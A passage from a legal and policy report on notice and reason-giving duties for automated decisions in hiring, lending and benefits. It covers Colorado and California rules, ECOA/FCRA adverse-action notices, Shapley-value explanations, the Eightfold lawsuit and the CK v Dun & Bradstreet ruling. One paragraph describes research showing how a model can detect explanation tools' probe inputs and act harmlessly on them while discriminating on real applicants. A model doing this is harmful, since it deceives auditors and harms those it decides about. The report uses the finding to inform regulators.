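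A sincere reviewer can also come to approve whatever the program proposes. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters put in less effort when their software was more accurate. An employer could therefore meet California's test in the first month and fail it a year later without changing any procedure.

Colorado's draft rules address the problem by making the employer prove that its reviewer mattered. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed a presumption that an output such as a rank or score materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it or it screened what they saw, and the decision was consistent with it. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips notes that this presumption would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

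The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the output was only a minor factor. The department published two versions of what "minor" means and asked for comments. Under the stricter version, an output with more than a trivial or incidental effect would not be minor, even if other factors counted for more. The employer could show, for example, that the recruiter had recorded her own judgment before she saw the ranking. Under the looser version, an output would be minor if it was not a "substantial factor". The employer could show that a knowledgeable person with authority to decide had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the result.

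The department chose the looser version in its interim draft of 6 October 2026 and kept the presumption. The looser version makes it easier for employers to avoid the duty. A recruiter who knows that the software ranked someone 380th may read the application looking for faults, and will often find some. Her review may satisfy the looser version even though the ranking shaped it. If she writes down her view before seeing the ranking, the ranking cannot have influenced it.

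Business groups think the presumption still goes too far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the looser version, but argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer may indeed agree with an accurate program for her own good reasons, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the program influenced her. But the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence, and the employer has all of it. The employer could ask the recruiter to assess 40 random applications before she sees their ranks, and record how often she and the software agree.

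Crenshaw also wants the department to exclude programs that apply fixed rules set by people, such as eligibility thresholds, because they involve no discretion. The income check that stopped Maria's housing benefit was such a program. It applied the limit correctly, but to another woman's wages, and this exclusion would leave people in Maria's position without a notice.

The securities industry association SIFMA (2026) asked instead that automated sorting of cases for human review not count as material influence. Such sorting is fairly harmless if a person examines everyone the software screened out. But the recruiter's list also sorts applications for human review, and nobody reviews 390 of them.

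A low threshold seems right for notice, even if lawmakers prefer a higher one for costlier duties. The employer can add a few lines to its application form at almost no cost, whereas 390 individual explanations or appeals would take substantial work. Under a high threshold, some applicants would receive no notice, and they could not question the employer's claim that a person made the decision because they would not know that the employer had used software.

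### When the notice is due and what it must contain

Notice is most useful when it comes before a decision and the person can still influence the outcome. An applicant with bipolar disorder, like Kyle Behm, might ask for another kind of assessment if told that software will use a personality test to screen applicants. Someone with a gap in her employment history might explain it. After a rejection, the same information can help only with a complaint or the next application.

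California requires a business to give the notice before or when it collects the personal information it plans to process. The recruiter would normally give it on the application form. As Zweifel-Keegan describes it, the business must explain which categories of personal information affect the output, what type of output the system produces, whether that output is the only factor in the decision, and what the human does. The business must also explain how to opt out, how it would make the decision without the system, and how to get more information, and must state that it may not retaliate against people who use these rights.

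The right to opt out is limited. A business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It does not have to offer either if it uses the system only to assess whether someone can do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The employer in the example might well qualify for this second exception. Its applicants would then receive a good description of the ranking software but would have no right to opt out of it.

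Smaller employers may owe no notice under California's rules, which apply to a business that has annual revenue above about 28 million dollars, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law has no size limit and also covers non-profit organisations.

The GDPR's timing is similar to that of California's rules. An organisation that makes decisions covered by Article 22 must mention them when it collects data from the person, or normally within a month if it gets the data elsewhere. It must give meaningful information about their logic and likely consequences, and the person can ask for this again later under Article 15(1)(h). The UK still requires privacy information to mention such decision-making. The 2025 Act also requires organisations that have taken significant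 automated decisions about people to give them information about those decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

Colorado requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice before the deployer uses the system to materially influence a decision. The notice must make clear that the deployer used or will use such a system in a decision affecting the person, and explain how to get more information. It does not have to describe the data or the software's role, because the fuller disclosure comes only after an adverse outcome. A prominent public notice is enough, including a link near where the person applies.

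The AI Act requires even less detail. Article 26(11) obliges deployers to tell people that they are "subject to the use" of a high-risk system, but sets no deadline or form. The Act's preamble adds that the information should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation under Article 86. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, requires employers to give ten business days' notice before using the software.

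From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations' privacy policies must list the kinds of personal information that their programs use, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds to which programs contribute substantially and directly. The organisations do not have to send anyone a notice. A journalist or regulator could use these lists to find out which kinds of decisions each company automates. A job applicant is unlikely to read the policy, and if she does, she will learn that the company uses software in hiring, but not necessarily that it used software on her application.

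A notice can meet a formal duty and still be of no use. An employer could write "We may use automated technology to process your application" even if its software only sends out confirmation emails. The applicant cannot tell whether a program will reject her, what it will look at or whom to ask. A more useful notice would read: "Software will rank your application using your CV and your test answers. A recruiter will normally read only the ten highest-ranked applications. To ask for a different assessment, write to us before you take the test." This version includes the fact that the 390 most needed to know, that nobody was likely to read their applications.

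Colorado's wording would arguably rule out a notice that says the deployer "may use" a system, since the deployer must disclose that it "used or will use" the system. The state's August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also requires notices to be in plain language, available in the languages the organisation normally uses with people, readable on a phone, and not misleading. These rules are sensible, but an employer could follow all of them without disclosing how many applications a person will read.

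Timing can also make a notice useless. A bank might include one in the papers a customer signs when she opens an account, and then use a program to close the account six years later. An organisation can avoid this by repeating the notice when a decision is near. This is easy when the person is filling in a form, but harder when the organisation starts the process itself, as when an agency reviews existing benefits, because the person may not know a decision is coming.

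### Colorado's two laws

Before this law, Colorado passed a much broader one, the 2024 AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205). According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. They had to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race or sex. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess the impact of their systems, and notify people when a system was involved in a consequential decision about them. Governor Jared Polis, who signed the Act, and Attorney General Phil Weiser had reservations about it, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* recounts. The legislature postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026.

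In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that targeted the Act as "excessive State regulation", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the Act violated several parts of the US Constitution, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement. The pause protected organisations from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

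The Colorado General Assembly's official record of the replacement bill, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that a senator introduced it on 1 May. The Senate approved it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, and the 2024 Act never took effect.

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, but keeps disclosure as its main requirement. It covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits, with special arrangements for insurers, health providers and some others. Discrimination law still applies, and using software is no defence. But deployers no longer have to look for discrimination in advance under this law, so a biased system is more likely to be discovered only after it has harmed people.

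If a decision has an adverse outcome, a deployer in Colorado has thirty days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data used. The person can ask for instructions on correcting wrong data, and for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. Careful human review in Colorado is therefore partly a duty that follows an adverse outcome, while an employer in California can use it before the decision to avoid the rules.

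The statute does not expressly require the deployer to give the reasons for the outcome, but the attorney general's August draft would. A deployer would have to state the principal reasons with some precision. Citing "internal standards" would not be enough, but citing credit score and length of employment would be. If the decision rested on a score, the deployer would have to tell the person the score and which data went into it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant must pay a larger deposit because a program predicted a high risk of property damage. The landlord would have to disclose the score, 82 out of 100, and that it came from the tenant's rental history and credit score.

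The October draft would require deployers to name their data sources, including particular data brokers, courts, schools and employers. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for organisations with many suppliers and proposes naming categories instead, such as "public records". The burden may be real, especially because the draft presumes that deployers know where their suppliers got the data. But a category doesn't tell a person where to get an error corrected. A tenant whose file contains someone else's eviction needs to know which court or company supplied the record. Crenshaw's fallback, that deployers should name whoever supplied the data to them directly, would at least tell her whom to contact first.

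Colorado's statute itself also weakens the duty, because the deployer must disclose details of the system and its data only to the extent that the developer gives it the necessary information. The developer must supply what the deployer reasonably needs, but can withhold trade secrets if it tells the deployer that it is withholding something. A deployer can therefore be excused from disclosing details that the developer did not supply, whereas the CFPB's withdrawn circular gave lenders no such excuse.

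Weiser had until 1 January 2027 to adopt final rules, which were still an interim draft at the public hearing on 26 October 2026. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, urged the department to strengthen the draft, while business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time to comply. The Chamber wants at least twelve months after the final rules appear. The department offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjusted.

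The lawsuit has left some doubt about the starting date. The April order gave xAI 28 days after Colorado adopted a new law or new rules to seek an injunction or amend its complaint (HR Dive, 2026). The case was still open on 1 June, when Gibson (2026) summarised it in *xAI v. Weiser*. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing in October and that enforcement remained suspended. But the order suspended enforcement of the 2024 Act, and the state has since prepared to enforce the replacement. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date for the new duties. A court could still order a delay, but organisations would be unwise to count on one.

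Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties. Until 2030, the office must normally give an organisation sixty days to correct a violation before suing, if it considers a correction possible and the violation was neither knowing nor repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, so an applicant who never receives her notice can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue the employer under this law.

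## Giving reasons after a refusal

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse an applicant, whether a loan officer or software makes the decision. Most of the newer notice laws first require a judgment about whether software played a large enough part in the decision, but the lending rule does not. The statement of reasons does not have to mention software, so an applicant can learn why the lender refused her without learning that a program made the decision.

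Two statutes apply to most refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires the lender to say why it refused. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires the lender to say which outside information it used and where that information came from.

### What the lender has to send

Regulation B contains the detailed rules under ECOA. The Federal Reserve wrote them, and Congress moved responsibility for them to the CFPB in July 2011, as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) records. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how to apply the rules on refusals.

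ECOA gives a lender 30 days to tell an applicant the outcome, starting when the lender has everything it normally considers. As the Federal Reserve Board (2011) explained when it revised the sample letters, a lender that refuses can either send its reasons straight away or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. If it only tells her of the right, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 to answer. If both use all the time allowed, she could wait four months for the reasons, and she will never get them if she overlooks the sentence about her right.

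The reasons must be specific. Regulation B says that a lender may not simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or tell the applicant that her score was too low. The reasons must also be the real ones, and the commentary explains where to find them for each way of deciding:

- If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from the parts of the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed.
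- If a scoring system made it, they must come from the factors that the system scored.
- If the lender uses both in turn, they must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring stage and then fails a loan officer's review gets the loan officer's reasons.
- If the score falls in a grey band and a loan officer then refuses, they must come from both stages.
- If one fact leads to automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must name that fact.

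A lender also can't refuse someone for an "incomplete application" if it had enough information to decide and did so on other grounds.

These rules require little explanation. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short, and need not say how much a factor counted. Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help, and lenders treat four as the norm. Four is sensible for a scoring formula with eight or ten factors, because a longer list would mix the factors that led to the refusal with ones that barely mattered. It is less suitable for a model with hundreds of inputs. If twenty factors each account for a twentieth of an applicant's shortfall, a list of four covers only a fifth of it, and she could fix all four and still fall well short.

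Sometimes a company other than the lender sends the notice. For example, a car dealer may pass one application to several lenders and reply for all of them. The commentary allows this if the notice names each lender and makes clear which reasons came from which lender. A lender is not liable for the dealer's mistakes if it gave the dealer accurate information in time and keeps reasonable procedures to prevent errors.

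### Which reasons come first

With a scoring formula, a lender can easily see how many points an applicant got for each factor. It is harder to say which factor caused the refusal, because nearly everyone scores below the maximum on nearly everything. To identify the cause, the lender needs a benchmark to compare the applicant's scores with.

Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant, Nora, gets 170. Her points come from five factors, including utilisation (the share of her credit card limits that she is using) and inquiries (recent checks of her credit file by other lenders).

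| Factor | Nora | Average just above the cutoff | Nora's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Nora's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 15 | 45 | **30** | 35 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 36 | 6 | 55 | **25** |
| Inquiries | 10 | 26 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Income | 60 | 52 | none (8 ahead) | 50 | none (10 ahead) |
| Payment record | 55 | 46 | none (9 ahead) | 40 | none (15 ahead) |
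| Total | 170 | 205 | 35 | 200 | 30 |

The commentary allows either comparison. One method picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The other uses the average of all applicants. By the first method, Nora's main problem is utilisation, and by the second it is the length of her credit history. The lender may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

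If the lender lists three reasons, both methods give Nora the same three in a different order. If it lists two, the first method gives her utilisation and inquiries, and the second gives her credit history and utilisation. This matters to her because she can reduce her utilisation in a month or two by paying off her cards, while her credit history only gets longer with time. It also matters to anyone looking for discrimination. Younger people tend to have shorter credit histories, and a lender that compares Nora with people just above the cutoff and lists two reasons will leave out the factor most closely tied to her age.

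The comparison with people just above the cutoff seems better for someone who wants to apply again. If Nora raised her utilisation points to 45, the average for those people, she would have exactly 200 and pass. If she raised her points for credit history to the average of all applicants, she would have 195, and the lender would refuse her again even though she had dealt with its top reason.

Another drawback of using the average of all applicants is that it depends on who else applies. If the lender advertises to students and the average for credit history falls from 55 to 40, Nora's shortfall on that factor shrinks from 25 to 10. If the other averages stay the same, utilisation then becomes her top reason, even though neither she nor the formula has changed.

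A lender can truthfully call either factor a principal reason, but to call one *the* reason, it would have to say which applicants it is comparing Nora with. Regulation B does not require the lender to identify that group. Adding a line such as "compared with applicants who narrowly qualified" would take almost no effort and would tell Nora how to read the list.

### What the credit report adds

The lender probably took much of Nora's data from a credit bureau. If so, the FCRA entitles her to a second set of information. The lender must name the bureau, give its contact details, and say that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. It must also tell Nora that she can get a free copy of her report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score, its date and who supplied it. The compliance site RegAlert lists these items. The lender must also disclose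 up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them.

Nora may therefore receive two similar-looking lists in one letter, one giving the reasons for the refusal from the lender's own system and one giving the key factors behind the bureau's score. Credit bureaus' scores do not normally include income, so if a lender refuses someone because her income is too low for the loan, the key factors will not mention it. The CFPB commentary so says that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA duty to give reasons. Telling an applicant that the lender used a credit report does not satisfy it either. If missed payments on the report led to the refusal, the lender must say so.

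Nora needs the bureau's details so that she knows where to complain. If her utilisation looks high because the report still shows the balance on a card she has paid off, she can dispute the entry. The bureau must investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. The lender does not have to reopen her application, but she can apply again with a corrected file. Maria, whose housing benefit stopped because of another woman's wages, similarly needed the figure that the agency used and someone with a duty to check it.

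Disputing a credit report works less well when the entries are right but the score is miscalculated. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a federal court in Georgia gave preliminary approval in August 2026 to a $100 million settlement with a credit bureau. The plaintiffs alleged that a coding error had altered some of the scores and other figures the bureau sent out between 17 March and 8 April 2022. A person refused credit in those three weeks could have received a notice with her score and its key factors, ordered her report and found every entry correct. To notice the error, she would have had to calculate the score herself or compare it with one from another week. The FCRA still helped, because it requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy" and lets people sue, but enforcing that requirement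 took a class action.

### Reasons from a learned model

The factors in a machine-learned model interact, so it has no table of points like the one for Nora. Many lenders calculate Shapley values instead. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players, and Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 as a method called SHAP.

The idea is to start from a comparison case and change its factors, one at a time, to the applicant's values. Each change moves the model's prediction. The size of the move depends on which factors have already changed, so the method averages over every possible order. For factor *i* among a set *N* of *n* factors, the value is

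$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

*v(S)* is the model's prediction when the factors in the set *S* have the applicant's values and all others have the comparison case's values. The bracket is the change in the prediction when factor *i* also takes the applicant's value. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. With two factors there are two orders, so each counts for half.

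Suppose a model predicts the risk that a borrower will default from two facts, utilisation and missed payments in the past year:

| Missed payments | Low utilisation | High utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 14% |
| One | 14% | 24% |
| Two | 16% | 30% |

A lender refuses an applicant with high utilisation and two missed payments, whose predicted risk is 30%. One possible comparison is with someone who has low utilisation and no missed payments, whose risk is 10%. If utilisation changes first, the risk rises by 4 points, from 10% to 14%. If it changes after missed payments, the risk rises by 14 points, from 16% to 30%. The Shapley value of utilisation is the average of these increases, 9 points. Missed payments add 6 points if they change first and 16 if they change second, so their value is 11. The two values add up to the full 20-point difference in risk, and missed payments are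 the top reason in this comparison.

The comparison could instead be with someone who has low utilisation and one missed payment, whose risk is 14%. Utilisation then adds 10 points if it changes first and 14 if it changes second, so its value is the average, 12. Missed payments add 2 or 6, for a value of 4. Utilisation is now the top reason by a wide margin, although the model and the applicant are the same and the arithmetic is right both times.

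Nora's case raised the same problem. If a model only adds up points and the comparison uses averages, Shapley values are exactly the shortfalls in her table. A lender could therefore fairly argue that Shapley values extend the methods in the commentary to more complicated models. But the lender still has to choose a comparison group, and now makes that choice in software, where a compliance officer may never see it.

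Learned models add some difficulties that the formula did not have. The number of combinations doubles with each new factor, so 30 factors give more than a billion. For many kinds of model, the software can only estimate the values from a sample of these combinations. Many combinations also describe people who could not exist. For example, the software may give a 22-year-old the credit history of a comparison case aged 50, and the model then has to predict the risk of someone whose borrowing began before he was born. That prediction has no basis in the model's training data, but the software still includes it in the average.

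The lender must then translate the model's inputs into reasons a person can understand. A model might use three separate measures of card balances, each with a Shapley value of 4 points, and one measure of missed payments with a value of 9. If the lender lists all four separately, missed payments come first. If it groups the three balance measures under "amount owed on cards", that reason totals 12 points and comes first. Grouping usually makes a notice clearer, but it also gives the lender another choice that affects the order of the reasons.

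### Testing the explanations

Researchers can't compare an explanation with a known set of correct reasons for a prediction, so they test explanation methods indirectly. One test is to change the factors that a method names and see whether the prediction moves more than it does when they change factors picked at random. If it doesn't, the method has not found what drives the model. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study by the US non-profit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, used this kind of test on tools from seven companies and on free ones, with consumer credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably found factors that mattered to the model's decision, but quality varied and no tool was best throughout. These results are fairly encouraging for lenders willing to test a tool on the model they use. Good results on another lender's model are much weaker evidence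 that the tool will work on theirs.

Another test is whether different methods give the same answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, ran six popular methods on the same models and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most and in what order. The data scientists they interviewed had run into such disagreements in their own work, had no principled way to settle them, and often went with the method they preferred. Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, since two methods may be making different comparisons, as in the examples above. But the reasons in Nora's notice would then depend on which method her lender's data scientist preferred.

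A lender could also mislead people on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how to do this by exploiting the impossible people that these two explanation methods generate. In one experiment, a model sorted real loan applicants by gender but used a second program to detect the artificial cases and apply a harmless rule to them. The explanations mostly reflected the harmless rule and could present it as the reason for a decision. A regulator who suspects discrimination therefore can't clear a lender by reading its explanations, and would have to test the decisions on real applications. The experiment is not evidence that lenders' notices are false, because no ordinary lender would build such a model by accident.

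Lenders can avoid much of this by using a model that is simple enough to read directly. They may lose some accuracy, depending on the data, and a lender can measure the loss by building both a simple model and a complex one. If the simple model is nearly as accurate, it is hard to see why an applicant should have to accept an estimate of the reasons for her refusal when the lender could have given her the real ones.

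### The withdrawn circulars

The sample letters attached to Regulation B contain a checklist of common reasons for a lender's decision. In Circular 2023-03, which followed its guidance on complex algorithms in Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that a lender may not tick the nearest item if the real reason is something else or more specific. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped or what she bought, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

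The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers who represent consumers, counted 67 withdrawn documents (NCLC, 2025). The circulars could still return, since the CFPB called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and promised further review, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). The CFPB still lists both as withdrawn.

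The withdrawal of Circular 2023-03 in May 2025 left the main requirements for the content of notices in place, so a lender that abandoned its procedures in response would have misread the law. Regulation B still requires specific reasons. Its commentary still says that they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it makes no exception for models that are hard to explain. An appendix to Regulation B also says, in almost the same words as the circular, that ticking the closest item on the form is not enough if it was not the factor actually used.

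When the circulars were withdrawn, lenders and applicants lost a federal regulator's public commitment to apply these rules to AI. Without the circulars, a lender can argue that an approximate reason is accurate enough, and a court would have to decide the point from wording that the Federal Reserve wrote with simple scoring formulas in mind. NCLC advises lawyers that they can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A judge may find the reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it. Venable, a law firm that advises businesses, points out that guidance like this shaped how companies modelled risk and how officials supervised them, even when the agency was not actively enforcing it. That seems right, and it suggests that the effects of the withdrawal will appear gradually, as lenders stop doing some of their checks.

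The same notice withdrew several interpretations of the FCRA, including ones on background checks, how bureaus must investigate disputes, and what they must show people who ask for their files. It also withdrew Circular 2024-06, which had applied the FCRA to algorithmic scores for job applicants. The withdrawal of this circular may matter more than the other two because the law it interpreted is much less clear.

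### Are hiring scores consumer reports?

Federal law gives Americans a right to reasons when they are refused a loan, but not when they are refused a job. Colorado's 30-day explanation requirement will cover hiring from January 2027, but most states have no similar rule. The FCRA could fill part of the gap because it covers reports used for "employment purposes" as well as credit. It clearly applies when an employer buys a criminal record check from an outside company. A lawsuit filed in January 2026 concerns whether it also applies when the company supplies a score.

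Eightfold AI, a California company, sells hiring software to large employers. Its customers include Microsoft, Chevron and Bayer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026). The software gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, and ranks applicants by score. Kistler and Bhaumik describe the scoring in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, drawing on the company's own publications. A language model first compares the applicant's CV with the job description. The software then works out features such as how far the skills overlap, whether the job would be a natural next step, and how closely the applicant resembles people who have done the job well. It combines these into a prediction, using what it learned from tens of millions of earlier pairings of candidates and jobs whose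 outcomes were known.

Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for two senior product manager jobs, through web addresses that contained "eightfold.ai/careers", and got no interview. She says that nobody told her a report on her would be produced, asked her permission, or showed her the report before the rejection. Sruti Bhaumik, who has more than ten years' experience in project management, brought the case with her. They claim that Eightfold skipped the procedure that the FCRA requires for a consumer report, so they do not have to prove that the score was biased or even wrong.

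That procedure is stricter than the one for credit in an important respect, because much of it comes before the decision:

1. The employer tells the applicant, in a separate document, that it will obtain a report, and gets her authorisation.
2. The employer certifies to the reporting agency that it has done this and will follow the remaining steps.
3. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer sends her a copy and a summary of her rights.
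4. She can ask the agency for her file and its sources, and dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete.

For the employer that ranked 400 applicants and rejected 390 unread, this would mean sending each of the 390 a copy of their report while they could still object. The employer could automate sending the copies but not handling the disputes, and to avoid that work it might well decide to read more applications or use a simpler tool.

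The case depends mainly on two definitions. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly engages in "assembling or evaluating" information on consumers to supply reports to third parties. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency that bears on matters such as a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and that someone uses to judge eligibility for credit, insurance or employment. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) identifies a third question for the court, which is whether the FCRA's exemption for information solely about a company's own "transactions or experiences" with the consumer applies.

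According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold argues in its motion that the FCRA does not apply because the company makes software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants give them. The argument has some merit, since a spreadsheet maker would not become a reporting agency because an employer used its product to sort CVs, or because it added a better formula. Eightfold also describes its match score as a comparison between a candidate and a particular job, rather than a general rating of the person.

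The analogy breaks down if the software brings in information that neither the applicant nor the employer supplied. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and records of internet activity, and infers traits from them. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes allegations that some applicants got labels such as "team player" or "introvert". A company that did this would be much like the credit bureaus of the 1960s that collected gossip. Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide. The plaintiffs can't say exactly what Eightfold held on them, and plead much of this "upon information and belief", because seeing their files is one of the rights they are suing for.

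A harder, intermediate case is software that reads only the CV the applicant sent, but judges it by what it learned from the careers of a billion other people. Circular 2024-06 would have favoured the plaintiffs here, because under it a developer could be "assembling or evaluating" information if it collected consumers' data to train the scoring algorithm, or drew on data from other employers or public sources to produce the scores. The word "evaluating" gives that reading some support, since scoring a CV is a way of evaluating it. But it could cover almost any hiring software that learned from past applicants, which Congress can hardly have considered in 1970. TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators should settle the matter and that a ruling for the plaintiffs would stretch developers' responsibility too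 far. That objection is stronger here than against a company that gathers outside information about each applicant, a practice the 1970 Act was written to control.

Even if the applicants won completely, they would get less than Nora gets from her lender. The FCRA would let Kistler see the report and correct a wrong job title in it, but it would not require PayPal to explain why it rejected her. The Act also lets an agency leave risk scores and other predictors out of the file it gives someone who requests it, so she might have to rely on the employer's copy of the report to see her match score. Disputing the score would also be difficult. A bureau can check whether an address is correct, but a score of 2.5 for "likelihood of success" is a prediction about a job she did not get, and it is not obvious what an investigator would compare it with.

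Employers are watching the case anyway because of the money at stake. The FCRA allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proof of loss, and the related California statute allows $10,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater. For one vacancy with 390 rejected Californians, damages could reach $390,000 under the federal law or $3.9 million under the state one. The lawsuit names only Eightfold, but Epstein Becker Green warns that Eightfold's customers could be drawn in later.

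Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to the federal court for the Northern District of California, and in April 2026 asked the court to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on 4 August and had not ruled by about the start of September. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. That helps Kistler and Bhaumik, because the dispute over what Eightfold collects would have to wait. If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs can demand documents from the company and may find out for the first time what was in their files.

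## Answering a request to explain how the decision was made

Nora's lender only has to list the factors behind its refusal, but in the EU, a person refused by an automated system can also ask how the system got from her data to the result. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that Article 22 covers. The organisation normally has a month to answer and cannot charge her. The GDPR does not define "meaningful", and lawyers disagreed about what counted as a sufficient answer until the European Court of Justice decided CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet in February 2025.

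### What CK got and what the expert wanted

Dun & Bradstreet told CK almost nothing when it said it had given her socio-demographic data "equal weighting". If the data were her age, sex and address, she would know that each counted equally, but not whether her address had raised or lowered her score. The statement also did not explain the refusal, since the company had shown her a favourable score.

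The Austrian ruling of 2019 that the company owed her more was final, but CK could not get it enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK took the city to court, and the Vienna court had to work out exactly what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four items as the minimum:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
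- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value (for example, everyone aged 30 to 39 might get the same number for age).

With these, CK or someone helping her could recalculate the score. But a company could make up a formula that gave the right score for one person. The expert therefore wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. A false formula would be unlikely to reproduce them all. The Vienna court thought no one could verify the company's account with less, but such a list could reveal other people's data and the company's method. The court asked the European Court of Justice how much of this information the GDPR required the company to disclose.

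### The procedure "actually applied"

The European Court of Justice held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it gave. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so a general description of its usual method is not enough if it calculated her score differently. If the company had withheld the profile it sent to the phone operator, CK could obtain it under her ordinary right to see her data. The company would also have to explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it had shown her.

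The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used.

Much of the expert's list fits these requirements. CK's data and the value she received for each factor would help her understand the result. The formula would not be enough on its own, but the judgment does not stop a company from attaching it. If the formula is simple enough to work out on paper, it may be the clearest explanation. The Court left the disclosure of material such as the list of other people's scores to a separate procedure for protected information, and did not give CK a right to see that list.

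The judgment largely settles a dispute that began before the GDPR applied. In 2016 Goodman and Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a "right to explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that the regulation mentions explaining a particular decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. They also noted that Article 15 repeats wording from the articles on what organisations must tell people before there is a decision to explain, and concluded that it required only a general account of how the system works. Selbst and Powles answered the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

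The Court's reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. The Court used the preamble to interpret Article 15, and argued that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. But the right is still narrower than its name suggests, because it applies only to decisions covered by Article 22. If a loan officer really made the decision, with a score as one consideration among several, this part of the GDPR does not require anyone to explain the score.

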